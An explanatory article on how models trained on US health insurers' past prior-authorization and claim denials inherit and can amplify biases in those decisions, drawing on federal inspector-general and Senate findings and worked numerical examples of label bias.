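# How models trained on insurers' past decisions learn to reproduce past rationing of care

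## How does an insurer's past decision become a training label?

Health insurers in the United States often require a doctor or hospital to get approval for payment before providing a service. This requirement, called prior authorization, is one part of utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether care is covered and medically necessary before, during or after the patient receives it. Prior authorization is especially common in Medicare Advantage, in which Medicare pays private health plans a fixed sum per member to provide Medicare benefits. These plans received more than 46 million requests in 2022 and refused about 3.4 million in whole or in part, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

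Each decision leaves a database entry that pairs a description of the patient and the service with an answer, approved or denied. A machine-learning model needs training data in exactly this form, so insurers can use their archives as an inexpensive source of data to train software that sorts new requests. Insurers are adopting such software quickly. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for processing claims. These figures include all kinds of AI, not only models trained on an insurer's own past decisions.

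A denial can reflect budgets, company policies, missing paperwork and reviewers' habits as well as the patient's medical need. A model that predicts denials well may reproduce the effects of all of these.

### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has just had surgery for a broken hip. Her hospital doctor orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. Because she belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the hospital almost certainly needs the insurer's approval first, which is called prior authorization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that in 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require prior authorization for these stays.

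The request may go to a contractor instead of the insurer. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined nursing-facility requests. In June 2024 a single contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the requests reviewed. Hospital staff could enter the patient's details in naviHealth's online portal or answer a set of questions by phone.

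Employees without clinical training may settle administrative questions, such as whether the plan's terms include the service. The insurer must then judge whether the patient's condition warrants the service, a coverage standard called medical necessity. A nurse typically compares the hospital's notes with the coverage criteria, approves the stay if the patient meets them, and escalates the case if in doubt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* section requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review any request that the insurer expects to refuse, even partly, on grounds of medical necessity.

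Suppose the physician concludes that this patient could recover at home with visiting therapists, and denies the stay. The patient can then appeal through five levels. The insurer first reconsiders its decision. If it upholds the denial, the case passes automatically to an outside reviewer hired by the government. After that, she can go to a Medicare hearings office, an appeals council and finally a federal judge. In the inspector general's data, patients and their providers appealed only 18% of nursing-facility denials.

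The best public guide to the resulting records comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Mulcahy (2025), in *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, a CMS memo, set out the fields that Medicare Advantage insurers will have to report for every decision. CMS planned a voluntary pilot for 2026 and expected to extend the collection to all plans in 2027. The fields are a reporting format, and an insurer's internal system may hold much more. For the patient above, the entries would look roughly like this:

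| Step | Fields in the CMS specification | Entry for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital sends the request | Who asked, provider number, service code, diagnosis codes, date received, standard or expedited | Contracted provider; nursing-facility stay; hip fracture; expedited |
| Administrative check | A reason code if the request fails, such as benefit limit, excluded coverage or procedural error | None, because the request passes |
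| First clinical review | Whether the plan applied its own internal criteria; whether an outside vendor took part | No; yes |
| Physician review | Reviewer's qualification: physician or other professional | Physician |
| Decision | Fully favorable, partially favorable, adverse or dismissed; one primary reason for a denial; date | Adverse; lack of medical necessity |
| Appeal | A row in a separate table, with the original case number and a new outcome | Fully favorable |

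The insurer records only one primary reason for each denial, even when several contributed. A successful appeal adds a row to a separate table and leaves the original row unchanged, and only the case number connects the two. An engineer who exports only the table of initial decisions will therefore train the model on the label "adverse" for this patient, even though the insurer later approved her stay.

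The definition of a denial also varies between forms. CMS's *Part C Organization Determinations, Appeals, and Grievances (ODAG)*, a protocol for auditing the same insurers, has them put a request for several services on one row and enter it as denied if they refused any part. An insurer that approved nine items out of ten would enter "denied", but in the newer specification it could enter "partially favorable".

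### From record to label

Supervised learning turns such records into a model. Each past case supplies features *x*, which are facts known before the decision, and a training label *y*, which is 1 if the insurer denied the request and 0 if it approved it. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its output, a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible in the past cases. For a new request, the model computes the score from the features alone. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.8 means that about 80% of similar past cases ended in denial. Someone then chooses a threshold. Requests that score above it might go to a human reviewer, while the rest receive automatic approval.

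Training uses only the features and the labels, so the meaning of the score depends entirely on what the labels recorded.

A decision label is a training label that records what an insurer decided, not what the patient needed. A proxy label is a recorded quantity, such as cost, used in place of an unrecorded quantity of interest, such as illness. Whether a decision label is also a proxy depends on what the model is meant to predict. A hospital that wants to predict whether an insurer will refuse to pay can train a model directly on past refusals. If an insurer trains a model on the same refusals to predict whether a patient needs a nursing-facility stay, it is using them as a proxy for medical need.

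Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and the quantity it stands for, larger for some kinds of case than for others. In an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 requests for home oxygen, and 10 of every 100 for nursing-facility stays, are medically unjustified. The insurer denies 10 of the oxygen requests and 25 of the nursing-facility requests. A model that fits these decisions perfectly will give nursing-facility requests an average score of 0.25, and the extra 0.15 has nothing to do with medical need. If the insurer had denied 25 of each, both average scores would be too high, but the comparison between the services would still be correct.

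Part of such a gap may be rationing, which here means limiting care that would benefit patients, either openly through rules and budgets or indirectly through denials and paperwork. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Medicare, for example, has a public and lawful limit of 100 days on covered stays in a skilled nursing facility, even for patients who would benefit from a longer stay, and it charges patients a share of the cost after day 20. Some refusals are not rationing, because the requested care would not help. Georgetown CHIR, a health insurance research center, notes wide agreement that prior authorization can reduce unnecessary, duplicate or harmful care, though it can also delay or block care that patients need.

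Other denials have no such justification. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the basic services that traditional Medicare covers, but HHS OIG (2022) re-reviewed a sample of requests they denied in 2019 and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If a training set has only two labels, approved and denied, then the day-101 patient, the patient the service would not have helped and the patient the insurer wrongly refused are all labeled denied.

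### How one research team made its labels

Archives do not always have a column marked "denied", and when they don't, somebody has to construct one. Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026) describe that work in unusual detail in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*. They used claims, which are the bills providers send after care, rather than prior authorization requests. A single US payer decided all the claims between October 2017 and July 2024. A claim contains several lines, one for each billed service, and the team predicted the outcome of each line separately. The raw extract had 1,048,575 lines because an earlier export cut the data off at the maximum length of a spreadsheet. About a third were exact duplicates, and removing these and some faulty records left 678,881 lines.

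None of the extract's 96 raw fields gave the outcome, so the team counted a line as denied if it carried a claim adjustment reason code, which a payer uses to explain why it did not pay a line as billed. They compared this rule with a second plausible one, which counted a line as denied if the recorded denial amount was above zero. The two rules agreed on 90.8% of lines. On all the others, the payer had attached a code but taken back no money, and the team decided to count these as denials too.

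The team's rule labeled 31.9% of lines as denied, while the second rule would have labeled about 22.7%, by subtraction. Close to three in ten of the "denied" labels therefore exist only because the team chose one of two reasonable definitions over the other. Weighting by dollars instead of counting lines gives a denial rate of 42.5%.

Judging by their codes, some of these labels have little to do with medicine. The most common code, at 11.8% of denials in the training data, means that the claim lacked information the payer needed. The next four mean that the patient was enrolled in hospice, that the payment for another service already included this one, that the provider had billed the wrong payer, and that the plan did not cover the charge. Together the five codes make up about 38% of denials, and none means that the patient's condition did not warrant the service.

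With the labels fixed, the team built 26 features and discarded any field that the payer fills in during or after its decision. One of the surviving features was the past denial rate of the provider's specialty. To keep small specialties from getting extreme values, the team pulled each rate toward the overall average:

*r* = (*d* + 50*p*) / (*n* + 50)

Here *n* is the number of past lines from the specialty, *d* is how many of them the payer denied, and *p* is the denial rate across all the training lines. When *p* is 0.316, a specialty with 30 denials in 50 lines gets a value of about 0.46 instead of 0.60. Past denials therefore entered the model both as the label and as an input. Using them as an input made no measurable difference in this dataset, where the model predicted just as well without its four provider features. Most of its predictive power came from financial features such as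 the claim's total charge.

The team fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on claims created before 21 July 2023 and tested it on 139,615 later claim lines. At a threshold of 0.469, it correctly flagged 34,850 of the 46,100 denied lines and wrongly flagged 17,574 lines that the payer accepted. Its accuracy was 79.4%, against 67.0% for a rule that always predicts "accepted". Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen denied line scores higher than a randomly chosen accepted one, was 0.865. If the threshold is raised to 0.671, the model flags only a fifth of all lines, and 83% of those were denied, but it misses half the denials.

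All of these figures measure the model's agreement with the payer. If the payer wrongly denied a line and the model predicted the denial, the prediction still counts as correct. Jadoon and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a model trained on one payer's decisions will reproduce any systematic bias in them, but they did not measure this. They also had no data on race, ethnicity or income, so they could not look for the most commonly studied disparities.

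### Who uses the prediction

Jadoon and colleagues designed their tool for providers. Billing staff can check a flagged line and correct it before they send the claim, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review and does not keep a patient from care. Kim, Sridharan and colleagues' *Deep Claim* (2020) described an early tool of this kind, a neural network of the same name trained on 2,905,026 claims from two US health systems to predict whether, when and how much a payer would pay. They made their labels from a selected list of reason codes, 14 at one system and 19 at the other, whereas Jadoon's team later counted any code.

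Insurers use predictions to sort the requests they receive, and the score can affect whether a patient waits. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that would separate procedures to approve automatically from those staff would review. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in the company's internal documents that the model weighed the service's current denial rate, among other factors. The past denial rate in that design is an input, like the specialty rate in Jadoon's model, rather than a label. CVS went further and trained a model on its own earlier authorization requests. The insurers told the subcommittee that their automated tools could only approve requests and that physicians issued every final denial based on medical necessity. Even so, a service with a history of denials is more likely to be sent to staff review, which is slower and can end in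 a denial.

Mello and colleagues warn that training on insurers' past decisions can entrench old errors, because the model treats each historical denial as reliable evidence that the care was inappropriate. They extend the warning to tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If an insurer has rarely reversed its denials of some service, the tool will predict few successful appeals, and the insurer will have less reason to stop denying that service. This is an argument about incentives, and their brief does not measure how often it happens.

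## What do past denials record besides medical need?

A past denial can reflect unmet clinical criteria, missing paperwork, company rules, reviewers' habits, cost targets, or how well anyone argued the patient's case. Several of these can affect the same request, though the record lists only one.

The reasons insurers do record are not very informative. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* tallied the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The largest category was "other", at 36%, followed by administrative reasons at 25%. Lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5%. It probably accounts for a larger share of denials in prior authorization, where the main purpose is to judge medical necessity. Still, someone usually has to reopen the file to learn the actual reason for a denial.

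### What outside reviewers found in the files

The best evidence of this kind comes from HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The inspector general's staff obtained a list of every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, covering nearly 80% of the program's members, issued between June 1 and 7, 2019. Staff randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials, grouped by how many denials each insurer had issued, and later removed three that were ineligible.

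Experts in Medicare's coverage and billing rules read each file and settled the purely administrative cases. When a case depended on medical need, a physician in a suitable specialty examined the patient's records. If that physician thought the service necessary, or wanted to consult colleagues, a panel of three physicians discussed the case. The team faulted a denial only if the panel agreed that the patient needed the service and a coverage expert confirmed that the request met Medicare's other rules.

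The reviewers found that 33 of the 247 denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. After weighting the sample to represent all 12,273 eligible denials that week, HHS OIG estimated the share at 13.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%.

The review procedure somewhat favored the insurers. One physician could end a case by finding the service unnecessary, but only a panel of three could find it necessary. The reviewers also saw only the records that the insurers sent them. On the other hand, some of the faulted denials may have been lawful. Insurers could add their own clinical criteria if these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, and CMS's guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell whether some of the criteria met that condition. The 13% therefore estimates how often traditional Medicare would probably have covered a denied request, and is not a count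 of violations.

Reviewers agreed with the other 87% of denials, which is good evidence that unmet criteria explain most denials. Some of these requests failed on an administrative point, so the 87% figure does not measure how much of the denied care was medically unnecessary.

Two HHS OIG reports from June 2026 compare denial rates at 19 insurers in June 2024, without judging individual cases again. One is the nursing-facility report discussed earlier. The other, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay): long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, often for weeks, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy after events such as strokes.

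Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for rehabilitation facilities and 12% for skilled nursing facilities. KFF contrasts these rates with a denial rate of less than 8% across all services. But HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) notes that investigators could not determine from the data alone how many of the denials were inappropriate. They plan to review medical records for a sample of cases to find out. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), the plan for the series, lists one project as in progress and estimates completion in fiscal year 2028.

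### Company rules, paperwork and mistakes

The 2022 case files show how causes other than medical need end up in insurers' records of past decisions. HHS OIG assigned one or more causes to each denial it faulted, but had too few cases to estimate how common each cause is nationally.

Some insurers applied criteria that Medicare does not have. A 69-year-old patient still had pain and weakness in a hand five months after a fall, but the insurer refused an MRI because its criteria required an inconclusive x-ray first. The physician panel explained that an x-ray can miss injuries to the small bones, muscles and ligaments of the hand, and that delay could cause further harm. In another case, a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome needed a walker. The insurer denied it because the patient had already received a cane, and its rule treated canes and walkers as "same or similar" and allowed one such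 device every five years. The label "denied" in that case reflects the earlier purchase rather than the patient's risk of falling.

Such rules also change. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) describes a federal rule that, from the 2024 plan year, requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. Insurers may consider other information where Medicare's criteria are not fully established. An archive of decisions from 2019 to 2025 therefore covers periods before and after the rule took effect, and identical requests could have opposite labels.

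Some paperwork denials happen because the provider left out something the insurer needs, but in others the insurer already has enough information. One insurer denied a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence, citing a lack of records about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the provider had sent those records with the request. Another asked for the results of earlier scans before approving a chest CT for a smoker with a history of lung nodules, and denied the request when the provider did not send them within a week. HHS OIG judged the extra records unnecessary. In cases like this, the label depends partly on how quickly a doctor's office responds to the insurer.

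Other denials were mistakes. An insurer refused an injection for severe neck pain because it believed Medicare's local rule covered such injections only lower in the spine, but the rule had no such restriction. Mistakes played an even larger part in denials of payment for care already given. The inspector general estimated that 18% of denied payment requests met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's billing rules. Most of these denials in the sample came from human error or badly programmed systems. One insurer's software picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be out of network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. An error like this produces a batch of similar wrong labels, which someone with only the data could mistake for a deliberate policy.

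### Reviewers and cost pressure

Even clinicians who apply the same criteria can disagree. Humana, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, regularly had its reviewers meet to vote on sample cases, with the stated aim of making decisions more consistent. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained records of two such meetings from 2020, both about long-term care hospitals. In May, six of seven reviewers voted to deny the stay. In June, four voted to deny and three to approve. If a single reviewer had decided a request like the June case, the label would have depended heavily on which reviewer got it. Two votes are too few to estimate how often reviewers split this closely.

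Denial rates also vary with who processes the request. For nursing-facility stays, naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it processed in June 2024, other contractors denied 9%, and insurers that handled requests internally denied 11%, according to HHS OIG. These gaps might reflect differences in patients or in insurers' instructions, as well as in reviewing habits.

The Senate investigation also found that in late 2019 a lead medical director at Humana revised the templates that reviewers used to explain denials of rehabilitation and long-term hospital care. He called the changes "important for denial purposes" and wrote that the long-term hospital criteria were the biggest reasons the company could "uphold a denial on appeal". The changes also made the denial letters easier to understand and stated Medicare's criteria accurately, so they were not improper in themselves.

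In November and December 2021, Humana held much larger sessions on long-term care hospitals, with 128 and 125 reviewers. Both times, the correct answer to the sample case was a denial. In the December slides, Humana called these hospitals a "high-cost intervention", in italics, and told reviewers to deliberate over them as carefully as over high-risk or high-cost procedures. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The subcommittee took the rise as a sign that the emphasis on cost had increased denials.

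The timing fits, but much of the rise was probably a rebound from the pandemic. Humana had suspended some authorization requirements, and its denial rates fell in 2020. The 2022 rate was only 7% higher than the 2019 rate. The sessions also taught commonly used clinical guidelines, and other Humana training materials included cases that reviewers were supposed to approve.

The change at UnitedHealthcare is harder to explain by patients' needs. The company denied 10.9% of post-acute requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all services barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so the public totals did not show the increase. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no indication that members' need for post-acute care had fallen. The company was also introducing new automated tools in this period, and the mix of requests may have changed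 as the pandemic eased. Whatever the cause, a post-acute request was about twice as likely to be labeled "denied" in 2022 as in 2020.

Humana may have had a similar jump. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reports that Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 6.3% in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, though this compares a full year with a single month.

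Insurers have a financial reason to examine post-acute care closely, because their income per member is fixed and they save money by moving a patient to a cheaper setting. In 2018 traditional Medicare paid an average of $20,124 for a rehabilitation stay, $11,592 for a nursing-facility stay and $3,089 for home health services. Denial rates follow the same order as prices and are highest for long-term care hospitals, where the average payment in 2023 was $43,000, according to KFF.

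This pattern does not prove that cost drove the decisions. The more intensive settings have their own admission criteria, and an insurer concerned only with medical need might also deny requests for them more often. The inspector general found that for-profit plans denied long-term hospital and rehabilitation requests more often than nonprofit plans did. HealthDay reports this as a sign that financial incentives may play a role. The Humana slides show that managers raised cost with reviewers, but not that any reviewer denied care to a particular patient to save money.

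### Who can press a request

Two patients with the same condition can have different outcomes because one has more help. In one case from the 2022 re-review, a patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan. The insurer approved it after the provider sent more information and appealed, although the physician panel thought the original request was sufficient.

HHS OIG estimated that insurers reversed only 343 of the week's 1,631 faulted denials, about a fifth, within three months. Most of those reversals followed an appeal. In the sample, insurers reversed every faulted denial that someone had appealed, so the denials that stood were mainly ones nobody had appealed.

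Nursing home residents may be at a particular disadvantage. HHS OIG found that in June 2024, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of residents' requests for the more intensive care of a skilled nursing facility, compared with 11% of requests for everyone else. An insurer might assume that the nursing home's staff can provide enough care. Residents may also be less able to argue their case. HHS OIG did not establish the reason and recommended that CMS look into it.

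Public data cannot show whether poorer patients or members of racial minorities face more denials from Medicare Advantage insurers, because insurers report their decisions to CMS as totals for each contract.

### What differences between insurers can show

A 2024 federal regulation required insurers in several public programs to post their denial rates online by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures for 14 large insurers. The denial rate for non-urgent requests was between 2% at L.A. Care, a Medicaid plan, and 25% for Centene's plans on the federal marketplace, but these figures cover three programs with very different members. Among the six Medicare Advantage insurers, rates ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth.

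It is tempting to read these rates as a measure of strictness. However, a denial rate also depends on how many easy requests an insurer chooses to review. KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024 include the number of requests per member, so it is possible to calculate denials per member as well:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | about 13 |
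| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | about 13 |
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | about 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | about 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, yet they issued about the same number of denials per member. Elevance reviewed many more requests and approved nearly all the additional ones. Centene stands out on both measures. Denials per member cannot be calculated from the 2025 data, because insurers had to publish only percentages.

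Traditional Medicare is an even clearer example. It denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, a far higher share than the private plans did, but it requires authorization for only a few kinds of service, many of them prone to overuse. It received about 2 requests per 100 members that year, while Medicare Advantage insurers received about 170 per 100.

Exemptions further complicate the comparison. Under "gold card" programs, some insurers stop reviewing providers whose requests they almost always approve. The approvals for those providers then disappear from the archive, and the insurer's denial rate goes up even if no reviewer has become stricter. The rate also varies by market within one company. UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 11% in Medicaid and 21% on the marketplace.

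Comparing insurers on a single service is more informative. In June 2024, denial rates for skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23% across the 19 insurers that HHS OIG examined. All of them had to cover the same basic benefit. Their members' health and the hospitals they worked with differed, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Some of it probably reflects how the insurers made their decisions.

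### What review removes

Insurers argue that critics pay too much attention to a small number of bad decisions. Their trade association, AHIP, pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Responding to the 2026 findings, AHIP said that missing documents, out-of-network providers and excluded services could contribute to denials, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. It added that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider later supplied missing information. This defense is plausible, but it also supports the view that a denial is a poor record of medical need, since none of these reasons concerns the patient's condition.

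The industry also objects that the figures are old. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, said that health plans had dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all markets since 2024.

There is good evidence that review can cut low-value care. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization in some states for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips to medical appointments, to test whether this would save money while maintaining access and quality. According to KFF, the program saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare expanded it nationwide after it met the test's requirements. Medicare also reviews procedures such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, which had become much more common and are often cosmetic. Denials from programs like these may be a fairly good indication of whether patients needed the service.

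The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations itself cites research that favors the insurers on post-acute care. In some studies, including a 2018 comparison of hip-fracture patients by Kumar and colleagues, Medicare Advantage members used less of this care than people in traditional Medicare but did equally well or better, for example by returning to the hospital less often. If the results are right, some of the stays that insurers refuse would not have helped. But this research mostly uses data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denial rate surged. Average outcomes can also be good even when some patients who were refused care did badly.

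Other reviews seem to block very little care. Massachusetts required insurers to submit detailed data in 2025 and then banned prior authorization for a wide variety of in-network services. KFF reports that some of these services had drawn the most requests and had high approval rates. They include physical therapy and, for cancer patients, radiology.

### How many labels are wrong?

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, and HHS OIG estimated that about 13% of denials should have been approvals under Medicare's rules. Multiplying the two gives the share of all requests that ended in a wrong denial:

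0.074 × 0.13 ≈ 0.0096

In an archive of 100,000 requests, this would mean 7,400 denials, of which about 960 were wrong. Those errors would make up only about 1% of all the labels, but 13% of the "denied" labels. An engineer who checked a random sample of the whole archive might reasonably conclude that the labels were 99% correct and miss the much higher error rate among denials.

The calculation combines figures from different years and samples. The 7.4% covers all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2022 and includes partial denials, while the 13% comes from 15 insurers during one week of 2019, when looser rules applied. Even considering only the confidence interval around the 13%, the share of wrong labels could be from 0.7% to 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that every approval was correct, because the inspector general re-reviewed only denials. If insurers approved some care that patients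 did not need, the true share of wrong labels is higher.

The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across services. Advanced imaging, post-acute stays and injections were prominent among the denials that the reviewers faulted, but the sample was too small to estimate an error rate for each service.

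## What does a model learn from those decisions?

A model trained on an insurer's decisions learns how often the insurer denied similar requests, which is different from the chance that the care is unnecessary. Errors in the insurer's past decisions can shrink, persist or grow depending on how the insurer uses the model.

### The score estimates a denial rate

Suppose the insurer denied 28 of 100 past requests with identical features. The model has to give all 100 the same score. Training penalizes the distance between each request's score and its label (1 for denied, 0 for approved), for example by squaring it. With squaring, the total penalty for a score of *s* is 28(1 − *s*)² + 72*s*², which is smallest when *s* = 0.28. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for features *x* therefore approaches P(*D* = 1 | *x*), the probability that the insurer denied a request with those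 features.

Every denial is either correct or wrongful, so this probability is the sum of two parts:

P(*D* = 1 | *x*) = [1 − *q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*) + *q*(*x*) × *w*(*x*)

Here *q*(*x*) is the share of requests with features *x* that qualify, meaning that the patient needs the service and the coverage rules include it. Reviewers deny a request that does not qualify with probability *c*(*x*), and one that does with probability *w*(*x*). The first product is the chance of a correct denial, and the second is the chance of a wrongful one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same identity for any yes-or-no label whose error rates vary from case to case.

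If reviewers never made mistakes, *c* would be 1, *w* would be 0, and the score would equal the chance that the request does not qualify. Otherwise the score mixes need with reviewers' behavior, and the decisions alone are not enough to separate the two. A score of 0.52 could mean that 52% of similar requests did not qualify and reviewers denied exactly those. It could also mean that 20% did not qualify and reviewers denied all of those, plus 40% of the requests that did qualify. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProbLog4Fairness* that learning the error rates and the classifier together has no unique solution, so they take the error rates from expert knowledge or from a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels.

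In an early example from the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants developed a program to sort them, using its own admission files from earlier years as training data. The earlier decisions had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. The program reproduced this bias, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which quotes the British Medical Journal's verdict that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

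### Two groups with the same need

In an invented example, reviewers handle two equally large groups of requests, A and B, which could come from two hospitals or concern two kinds of patient. In each group, 80% of requests qualify. Reviewers deny every request that does not qualify, but they also wrongly deny 10% of the qualifying requests in A and 40% of those in B. Per 100 requests in each group, they deny 20 + 8 = 28 in A and 20 + 32 = 52 in B.

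Suppose the group is the model's only feature. Every request in A scores 0.28 and every request in B scores 0.52. If the insurer denies every request that scores above 0.5, it approves all of A and denies all of B. The gap in denial rates grows from 24 percentage points in the past decisions to 100.

This is the most accurate rule available if the past decisions are the standard. It matches 62% of them overall (72% in A and 52% in B), while approving everyone would match 60%. If need is the standard instead, approving everyone is right for 80% of requests, and the model's rule is right for 50%.

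Suppose the model also has a feature that shows perfectly whether each request qualifies. Requests that do not qualify score 1.0, qualifying requests in A score 0.10, and qualifying requests in B score 0.40. With the same threshold of 0.5, the insurer denies 20% of requests in each group, all correctly. The scores still contain the reviewers' bias, since B's qualifying requests score four times as high as A's, but both scores fall below the threshold, so the bias does not change any decisions.

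Insurers told the Senate investigators that their tools could only approve requests, and a third arrangement is closer to that description. The model has both features. The insurer automatically approves any request with a predicted approval chance of at least 90%, and the same reviewers decide the rest. CVS's model, described in a later section, also had an approval threshold. Qualifying requests in A have a predicted chance of exactly 90%, so they all pass. Those in B have a predicted chance of 60%, so they go to the reviewers, who wrongly deny 40% of them, as before. A's wrongful denials disappear and B's continue at the same rate, so the gap between the groups widens.

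| Features | Rule | Denial rate in A | Denial rate in B | Wrongful denials among qualifying requests, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reviewers decide) | Past practice | 28% | 52% | 10% and 40% |
| Group only | Deny above 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| Group and need | Deny above 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 0% and 0% |
| Group and need | Approve at 90% or more, review the rest | 20% | 52% | 0% and 40% |
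| Group only | Approve at 90% or more, review the rest | 28% | 52% | 10% and 40% |

In the last row, no request reaches 90%, so reviewers decide them all and the old gap does not change. Whichever arrangement the insurer picks, the new decisions may also become training labels for its next model.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and argues that a model becomes more biased than its data whenever its developers maximize accuracy on a biased outcome. In its account, traits associated with being Black become predictors of rearrest. Something similar happens in the second row of the table, but the third row is a counterexample to the general claim. That model fits the same biased labels as well as its features allow, but its decisions are less biased than the reviewers' own.

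### What the features reveal

Real features usually give only partial evidence of need. In the example, reviewers always deny requests that do not qualify, so the score simplifies to 1 − (1 − *w*)*q*. This is above 0.5 whenever *q* is below 0.5/(1 − *w*), which is 56% in A and 83% in B. A request whose records suggest a 70% chance of qualifying would therefore be approved in A and denied in B.

When the group is the only feature, every request has an 80% chance of qualifying, which is between these two cutoffs. Better clinical information moves requests out of the range where the groups get different answers. Suppose the records contain a test result that is positive for 90% of qualifying patients and 20% of the others, and that reviewers' mistakes do not depend on it. A patient with a positive result has a 95% chance of qualifying, and a patient with a negative result has a 33% chance. The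 insurer now approves requests with a positive result and denies those with a negative result in both groups. It denies 24% of requests in each group, and wrongful denials in B fall from 40% of qualifying requests to 10%.

A weaker test would not do this. If 70% of qualifying patients and 40% of the others tested positive, a patient who tested negative would still have a 67% chance of qualifying. The insurer would approve all of A but deny the 36% of B who tested negative, leaving a wider gap than the reviewers did.

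Features that reveal the group have the opposite effect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels in the training data to unfavorable ones, much as a reviewer's wrongful denial does. They left the test data unchanged and compared how often the models correctly gave members of each group the favorable label.

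In a dataset of chest X-rays, the favorable label was the presence of disease, because it leads to medical attention, and women were the disadvantaged group. With accurate labels, the gap between men and women was 1 percentage point. It rose to 9 points when the team changed 20% of the women's favorable labels, and to 48 points when they changed all of them. In an employment dataset that compared ethnic groups, the gap was 5 points with accurate labels, 5 with 20% of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels changed, and 9 with all of them changed. Neither of the last two gaps differed from the first by a statistically significant amount.

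The two datasets differ in how easily a model can work out the group from the other features. A separate model could tell men's X-rays from women's almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing. For ethnicity in the employment data, the AUC was only 0.68. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that best predicted the group, the altered labels had less effect on the gap. This agrees with a theoretical result from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) that a model inherits label bias to the extent that its inputs reveal group membership. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* also tests this result in an admissions experiment, which a later section describes.

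Hiding the group does not correct the wrong labels, though. In the employment data, the altered labels also made the model worse at recognizing favorable cases in the advantaged group. The same would happen in the A and B example if the model had the need feature but not the group. Qualifying requests from both groups would score 0.25, the average of 0.10 and 0.40. The gap in scores would disappear, but B's wrongful denials would count against A's patients too.

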